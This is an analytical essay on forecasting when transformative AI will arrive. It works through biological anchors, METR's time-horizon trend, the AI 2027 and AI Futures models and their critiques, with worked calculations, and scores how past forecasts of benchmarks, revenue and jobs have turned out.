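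When a forecast doesn't define its terms, other people tend to define them. The Hong Kong outlet etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* says that the report expects AI to surpass humans' broad intellectual abilities in 2027, and that AI will change from a tool into an entity that makes its own decisions. The report's prediction was two words long, and etnet added both of these descriptions.

Publications also relabel forecasts that had a definition. The newsletter article *AGI Forecasting* says that the "median AGI forecast" of *AI 2027* slipped from 2027 to 2030 over two years of updates. But 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year at publication, not his median, and the AI Futures Project's regular updates give dates for narrower milestones such as the automated coder. Some of the apparent delay may therefore come from comparing different quantities. A news headline listed in 80,000 Hours'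 *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes an expert as delaying the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Readers could easily mistake the date of a capability for the date of a catastrophe.

### Forecasting several milestones

An obvious remedy is to forecast several concrete milestones instead of one date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues describe a definition that suits this, because it splits human cognition into ten areas and scores AI on each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in areas such as long-term memory. Forecasts for each area would be more informative than a date for reaching 100% overall, which would again depend on the slowest area.

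Concrete milestones are harder to find for AI's effects on society. One question in *Long list of AI questions* is whether AI will have generated most of the design in at least 15% of new US patents. The question matters and has a precise threshold, but a "resolution council" would have to estimate the answer. In an online discussion, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a contributor described a similar difficulty with an expert survey from 2020 and 2021. The experts predicted that within ten years machines could automate 47% of the time people spend washing dishes, and the contributor wondered what that would even mean.

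Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by predicting outcomes that governments already count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. Health agencies can estimate those deaths without deciding whether AGI exists. But someone still has to judge whether progress was slow or rapid, and the scenario descriptions may not fit what happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected that even the slowest of an earlier set of scenarios for 2030 assumed extremely fast progress.

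Results on milestones also won't settle a disagreement about what the milestones mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But a person can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still have a long timeline if she doubts that benchmarks are good evidence of general ability. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

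Forecasters can make that disagreement explicit with a conditional forecast. Suppose two people both give AI an 80% chance of completing month-long software projects by 2028. If that happens, one sees a 70% chance that AI will be able to do most office jobs within five years, and the other sees a 10% chance. Their probabilities of both things happening are therefore 56% and 8%. Scoring them on the software milestone alone would not distinguish them, because they gave it the same probability. If AI reaches the milestone in 2028, the conditional forecasts can be checked by 2033, provided that the two agree beforehand on which jobs count and who will judge.

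## What timeline models add to expert judgment

A forecaster who gives AI an 80% chance of completing month-long software projects by 2028 may be relying on instinct. She could also calculate a date by choosing something measurable, such as computing power or the length of task that AI can complete, deciding how much of it the milestone requires, and estimating how fast it is growing. Most timeline models work this way. The amount required is usually the hardest part to justify, because it can't be observed until AI reaches the milestone.

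### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra applied this method to transformative AI in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors". She first used biology to make several estimates of the computation developers would need to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms. The lowest was about 10²⁴ operations, the amount a brain performs as a person grows up, and the highest was about 10⁴¹, the amount performed over the course of evolution. The estimates in between were for training a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain. Cotra weighted the estimates by how plausible she found them.

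She then estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required, and how fast cheaper chips and bigger budgets would increase the computation a developer could afford. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the second amount reaches the first. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

If developers need 10^R operations and can now afford 10^A, and the gap closes by g powers of ten a year, then

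Years to wait = (R − A) / g.

Suppose A is 24 and g is 0.375. The wait is then 16 years if R is 30 and 32 years if R is 36. Raising g by a fifth shortens the 16-year wait by less than three years. Records of chip prices and past algorithms give some evidence about g. No comparable record shows whether training an AI is more like raising one child or more like evolving a species, so the weights Cotra gave the anchors are largely a guess, and they influence the date most.

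### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts start from what AI systems can already do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The tasks in the paper range from single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which an expert can make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

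Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. Skilled people do the tasks while METR times them, and each AI system attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

The chance is 50% when t equals h. If b is 1, it reaches 80% when t is a quarter of h, so a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 3-hour horizon at 80%. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI spends working, which may be much shorter.

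In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists how the length of tasks AI models can manage has grown. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, managed tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 managed 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 managed 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 managed 3 hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

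To extrapolate, a forecaster counts the doublings between the present horizon and the one she thinks the milestone requires. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and

log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings.

In January, METR (2026) revised its data and gave three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The table applies each to Opus 4.6.

| Doubling time | Trend measured since | AI reaches one working year | AI reaches three working years |
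|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 131 days | 2023 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 196 days | 2019 | Early 2030 | Late 2030 |

Requiring three working years instead of one adds only 1.6 doublings, or five to ten months. The choice of trend matters more, since it moves the date for one working year by more than two years.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to a report in The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, starting from 40 hours in September 2026, models would be able to finish tasks that take a working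 year after 5.6 doublings, in the spring of 2028.

### What a long horizon would mean

The starting value is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had too few tasks hard enough to find its limit. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would reach one working year in March 2029 starting from the low value, or November 2027 starting from the high one. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR also warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. In January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

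The table also mixes figures from before and after March 2026, when METR corrected its method. The correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 include it, but the three doubling times predate it. The effect is probably small. If the correction took the full 20% off the end of the trend since 2024 and nothing off the beginning, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93, and AI would reach a horizon of one working year about a month later.

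A more serious problem is that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would amount to AGI. A computer scores all of METR's original tasks, so each must have an answer that a computer can check. METR itself lists other differences from real work, which Witkin cites in *Against the METR graph*. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since checkable programming is a valuable part of their work. But a one-year horizon on such tasks would not show that AI could run a year-long project whose aims change halfway through.

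Some of METR's November tests involved this less tidy kind of work. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's records of its own research suggest a much shorter horizon than METR's. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that AI agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. At that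 rate, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2030.

A curve through two points is crude, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. Still, the estimate is consistent with Naam's argument that the gap between benchmarks and AI's performance inside companies is widening. The extrapolations from METR's November figures and OpenAI's records use the same formula, but their dates are about two and a half years apart because they start from different kinds of work.

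### The *AI 2027* model and titotal's critique

*AI 2027* used the time horizon to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its staff. One of its two methods started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

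They gave a probability of about 40% to steady doubling, and about the same to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, the time needed for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The table shows what this means for the two requirements. It leaves out the model's further speed-up from AI helping with AI research.

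| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time with steady doubling | Time on the faster curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months (250 hours) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times as large as Jurkovic's. It takes more than two years longer to meet with steady doubling, but only eight months longer on the faster curve.

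In 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, examined the model's code and pointed out that the faster curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whatever its starting value. If AI could complete only tasks of 15 nanoseconds in 2025, the curve would still reach 10 working years in just under 45 months, about eight months later than if AI could complete tasks of 15 minutes. When a reader ran the published simulation with the 15-nanosecond starting value, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

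Titotal accepted that a curve with a strange limit can still be accurate for a few years, but he thought the forecasters had given little reason to choose this one. Infinitely many curves rise faster than an exponential, and they hadn't fitted theirs to METR's record. They had also treated the 15-minute starting value as exact, despite METR's wide error bars, and at first they did the same with the 10%.

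The forecasters' main argument for the faster curve was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubted that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects. The forecasters also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, so the public record missed some of the acceleration. titotal showed that a shrinking delay would instead make progress look faster than it was, because the releases come closer together than the advances behind them did.

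Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, dropped the argument about release delays, promised to correct a misleading graph and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. He had already started revising the model to allow for uncertainty about the 10%. The new version's median dates for the superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, but it still put the chance of one by the end of 2027 at between 25% and 40%. Lifland agreed that the shape of the curve was a fairly arbitrary choice, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He estimated that someone who was sure of steady doubling, but accepted the rest of the model, would still have to put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%.

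He still thought any forecast of AGI had to rely on intuitive estimates, and had assumed readers would realise this. Another participant replied that a forecaster who picks the inputs that feel right might as well draw the curve by hand if it is very sensitive to those inputs.

That description fits some parts of the model, but it overlooks how building the model affected the forecasters. Lifland said that building it had changed his mind and was a significant reason Kokotajlo moved his own date back to 2028. Someone who draws a curve by hand to match her opinion is unlikely to learn that the opinion doesn't follow from her other beliefs.

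### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project rebuilt its model at the end of 2025. The new version, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier version had, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The new model tracks effective compute, meaning the computation developers use for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Increasing effective compute produces more capable AI, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the forecasters have to decide how much effective compute it requires. At first they chose the time horizon they thought an automated coder would have, then used METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute would produce that horizon. They run the model many times, drawing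 the uncertain inputs from probability distributions each time, which gives a distribution of dates.

The predicted date depends most on the input that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that changing this number could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When a user of the December version set it to 1, so that the horizon grew exponentially with effective compute, the predicted arrival was 2042. He thinks the recent trend has arguably followed this exponential pattern. METR's measurements can't yet show whether he is right, because steady growth and slightly accelerating growth look much the same over a short and noisy record.

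The December model has 33 inputs, and METR's simpler one has 8. In the simpler model, AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032. That date moves back most when returns to software research diminish quickly or AI takes over research tasks slowly. METR concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification, which suggests that most of the 33 inputs have little effect on the forecast. But the gradual takeover of research by AI is an assumption of both models, so neither is evidence that it will happen.

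### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that anchoring the model to time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would, and people disagreed strongly about how fast the trend would accelerate. They added two other anchors, one of which is the annual revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on a general index of AI capability. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when its AI became an automated coder.

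The anchor they prefer is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In their simplest version, if U is the present uplift, U* the uplift at which AI becomes an automated coder and D the doubling time, then

Time to wait = D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. Together they give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and so a date of May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time, using alternative values from the August update.

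| Estimate changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | Autumn 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Requirement of 32 | September 2028 |

These dates are within three years of one another, while a single input could move the horizon-based date by 21 years. This is an improvement, but it depends on knowing how much AI currently helps, and the evidence conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April put it at 4 on average. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value and settled on 2.

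The doubling time depends even more on what staff report. In seven months, the uplift reported by Anthropic employees rose from 1.25 to 4, so the benefit (the uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because one of Anthropic's models had been unusually far ahead of the trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to 5 months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still correct if employees always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, but the real doubling time is longer if they exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI grows.

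The three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues called "a somewhat encouraging sign". It is a weak sign, because the same few people, who already had views about the date, chose the inputs for all three. Kokotajlo said he had guessed his inputs without working out the results first, but Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting some of his. All three anchors also use the same forecast of effective compute, so a mistake in it would affect them all.

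The forecasters then used their own judgment to adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, got from the model a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had similarly preferred 2030 to the *AI 2027* model's date of December 2028, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

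### A result the model had nearly ruled out

Kokotajlo's August median for the automated coder was November 2027, so it could not be checked within a few months. But the model also produces forecasts for the months in between, and one of these soon failed. In a November report on Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, on that guess AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland and colleagues reported that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by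 November.

Kokotajlo's forecast adds to the case for publishing models. If he had given only a date, he could have read METR's report as confirming that AI was moving fast, but his model showed that he had expected noticeably slower progress. A written model also makes it harder to hold inconsistent beliefs. For example, someone who accepts a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, a doubling time of 131 days and a requirement of one working year would have to give up one of the three to expect the milestone in 2040.

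The forecasters listed several possible explanations for the surprise, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no firm conclusion about which part of the model was wrong. Meanwhile, they kept only the simulations in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because the speed-up had grown more slowly between the two months than in most of the simulations they had kept.

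This filtering is reasonable if the model's structure is right and only the forecasters' inputs were poor. But the remaining simulations all started from inputs that had seemed unlikely in August, and they are wrong too if the structure is wrong. The forecasters therefore also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and asked why anyone had needed METR's report to believe what the companies were already saying about their pace.

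Several of the simpler extrapolations that point to 2027 use figures from Anthropic, so they are not fully separate support for that date. One extends the company's chart of how much of its research AI has automated, and others depend on METR's estimate of the company's recent pace. METR measured that pace by scores on well-specified tests, the kind of work where AI does best. Anthropic also withheld much of the data behind the report. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones, but she also called for much more and better evidence. Until other companies publish comparable figures, the agreement between these methods mostly reflects their shared data.

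## How AI forecasts have turned out

The pace that METR reported at Anthropic in November surprised even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were already among the earliest. Nobody can check his date for the automated coder yet, but hundreds of people have made shorter-range forecasts about AI whose dates have passed. Most of them underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been wrong in both directions.

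### Test scores and mathematics

Forecasters in the XPT, the 2022 tournament best known for its estimates of extinction risk, also predicted what AI would be able to do within a few years. Three questions were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

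| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, compared with 1 in 500 for the experts. But multiplying assumes the outcomes were independent, and the same advances in language models helped produce all of them. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the probabilities allow, all four happening would be surprising but not astonishing, with a chance of 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

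Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

LEAP's monthly surveys have put newer questions to a larger group of 339 experts and 60 superforecasters (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, almost matching his 2030 forecast more than three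 years early.

Forecasts of mathematical research were further off. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026, though checking it could take years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

### The LiveCodeBench Pro figures

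Published scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, are easy to misread because its problems change and vary in difficulty. The paper that introduced it, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, reported that the best model solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones. LEAP's forecasts covered only the hard problems. In late 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

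Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025; he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. He doesn't name the problem set. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the hard set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Eight out of 15 would be 53%, so Todd's figure could come from another model or another quarter's hard problems, but he doesn't say. Either way, the two figures don't establish a rise from 33% to 53%, and a difference of three problems would be weak evidence that one model was better than another. Both scores are well above the forecasts.

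### Who underestimated progress

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while experts did somewhat better. He blames his own errors on two mistakes. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores can rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. Going from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

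The ranking of experts above superforecasters is less certain than the general finding. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Among panelists who had answered the same question nine months before, superforecasters also raised their average rating of AI's importance by 2040 more than experts did, from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, compared with 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

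Some people have forecast AI test scores quite accurately. Epoch AI graded a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of the AI Digest newsletter, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (an expert's solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
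| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking-competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median was very close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than this group's forecast for a year earlier, so faster progress was not unforeseeable. The group did less well on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. It gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% to three increases, all of which happened. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of

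(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26,

slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%.

Cotra, who came third in the survey, reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on almost every test except FrontierMath. For 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year, and five harder ones that it probably wouldn't. When she checked the list in August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) on the same blog, AI had already earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, but was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. It seemed to her that AI was passing her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She used two AI models for much of the scoring, and they gave different answers on whether AI could organise a child's birthday party.

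### *AI 2027* and company leaders

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The scenario included so many dated figures that its forecasters could estimate how fast events were moving compared with it. In February 2026, they put the pace at about 65%, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). If r is the pace of events relative to the scenario, something that the scenario placed m months after its publication should happen after

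m / r months.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI advancing from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters adjusted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

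The 65% average combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion against $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. The figure for how much AI speeds up research was only 17%. The forecasters explained to Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping at the time of publication. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model that matched the scenario. But the graph they had published contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace it showed. The first figure is fairer for judging the model, and the second for judging what readers were told.

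The result also depended on how the forecasters averaged. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%, but they had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. Part of the increase may come from that change. They also acknowledged several misses that a percentage can't capture well. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, AI companies were less secure than the scenario assumed, and public concern about AI had barely changed in the survey they used.

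A pace below 100% of the scenario's does not necessarily mean the forecasters were too optimistic. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication their medians were later than 2027, so they should have expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario.

Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. In his experience, what they say will happen in six months takes six to 18 months. For AGI, this rule could imply very different dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Suppose one of them said at the end of 2025 that it was three years away. If leaders' forecasts are up to a year late however far ahead they look, it would arrive by the end of 2029. If things take up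 to three times as long as leaders say, it might not arrive until the end of 2034. We can't tell from short-range forecasts which pattern holds.

Few of the dates AI leaders have given for AGI itself have passed. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is among the next that can be checked. Redwood Research gave a stricter reading of that forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

### Revenue, output and jobs

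Forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was about half the actual figure for 2025, partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that even if forecasters had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple in a year, which was at the high end of what many of them assumed, they would have reached only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted only $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was making about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast for the end of the year is $225 billion, which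 may be an overcorrection.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This is compatible with the surprise about revenue, because $100 billion is about a third of one percent of the American economy, which is roughly $30 trillion a year, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and asks where the economic growth and job losses are. That is reasonable to ask anyone who forecast them by 2026. But it is easy to be right when forecasting little change over a year or two, as the success of the XPT's "no change" rule shows. People who expect transformative AI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2070 could both have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026, so the accuracy of that prediction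 is hardly evidence for either date.

### How much evidence twenty questions provide

A forecaster who underestimates AI on twenty tests may have made only one mistake. If she assumed that progress would return to its pace before 2024, that assumption alone could make her forecasts too low for mathematics, programming and computer use. Epoch AI notes that scores on the tests in its survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability.

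Suppose there are n questions, the errors on each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

With independent errors, it would be σ²/n. The number of independent questions that would provide as much information is therefore

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9, independent questions. Adding more barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty questions would count as about seven. Nobody has measured the correlation between errors in AI forecasts well enough to choose between these two values, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

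The difference matters when using the record to revise a timeline. Suppose a reader gives odds of 1 to 4 to the theory that AI progress has permanently sped up, and thinks each surprising score is three times as likely if the theory is true. Two independent surprises would raise the odds to 9 to 4, or a probability of 69%. Twenty would raise them to about 870 million to 1. A set of related test scores justifies a figure much closer to the first.

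A more varied set of questions would be more informative than AI questions alone, because the XPT's forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

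### From test scores to transformative effects

Forecasters with good short-run records disagree about the longer term, so those records can't yet be used to choose a long-term forecast. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. In the XPT, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

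One reason is the delay between a capability and its effects on the economy. Suppose someone's uncertainty has a standard deviation of three years for the date of the capability and ten years for the delay, and the two are independent. Her uncertainty about the total is

√(3² + 10²) ≈ 10.4 years.

If an excellent record on tests let her halve the first figure, the total would fall only to 10.1 years. She would need evidence about the delay, which test scores don't provide.

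Geoffrey Hinton's best-known forecast was wrong about how an AI capability would affect a profession. In 2016, Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years and that the profession would disappear. Radiologists are still at work ten years later. In a 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gave two reasons, neither of them about what computers could learn to do. He said that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had misunderstood the job because the radiologist he knew best only read scans and never talked to patients.

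The tests also favour AI. Cotra points out that she chose milestones that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI too. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes a similar complaint about METR's main graph, which covers only software and uses a 50% success threshold. Someone could forecast that graph perfectly without knowing when AI would be reliable enough to work unsupervised, since METR had no comparable results at 95% or 99%.

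Records from inside AI companies suggest that the gap is large. Naam estimates that AI completes 80% of research tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, and that *AI 2027* overestimated these lengths more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, so AI would close it in about two years if task lengths doubled every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that task lengths at OpenAI have been growing much more slowly than forecast, so the delay is getting longer. The best evidence against a large gap is that customers have paid far more for AI than forecasters expected, which would be odd if AI were good only at tests.

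### Dates that keep moving

Some changes to a forecast happen simply because time passes, though people often treat repeated changes as proof that the forecaster never knew anything. Suppose someone thinks that AGI, if it hasn't yet arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. Her median forecast is always about 13.5 years away, because 0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5. It would have been mid-2034 at the start of 2021 and mid-2039 at the start of 2026, a slip of five years even though her yearly estimate stayed at 5%.

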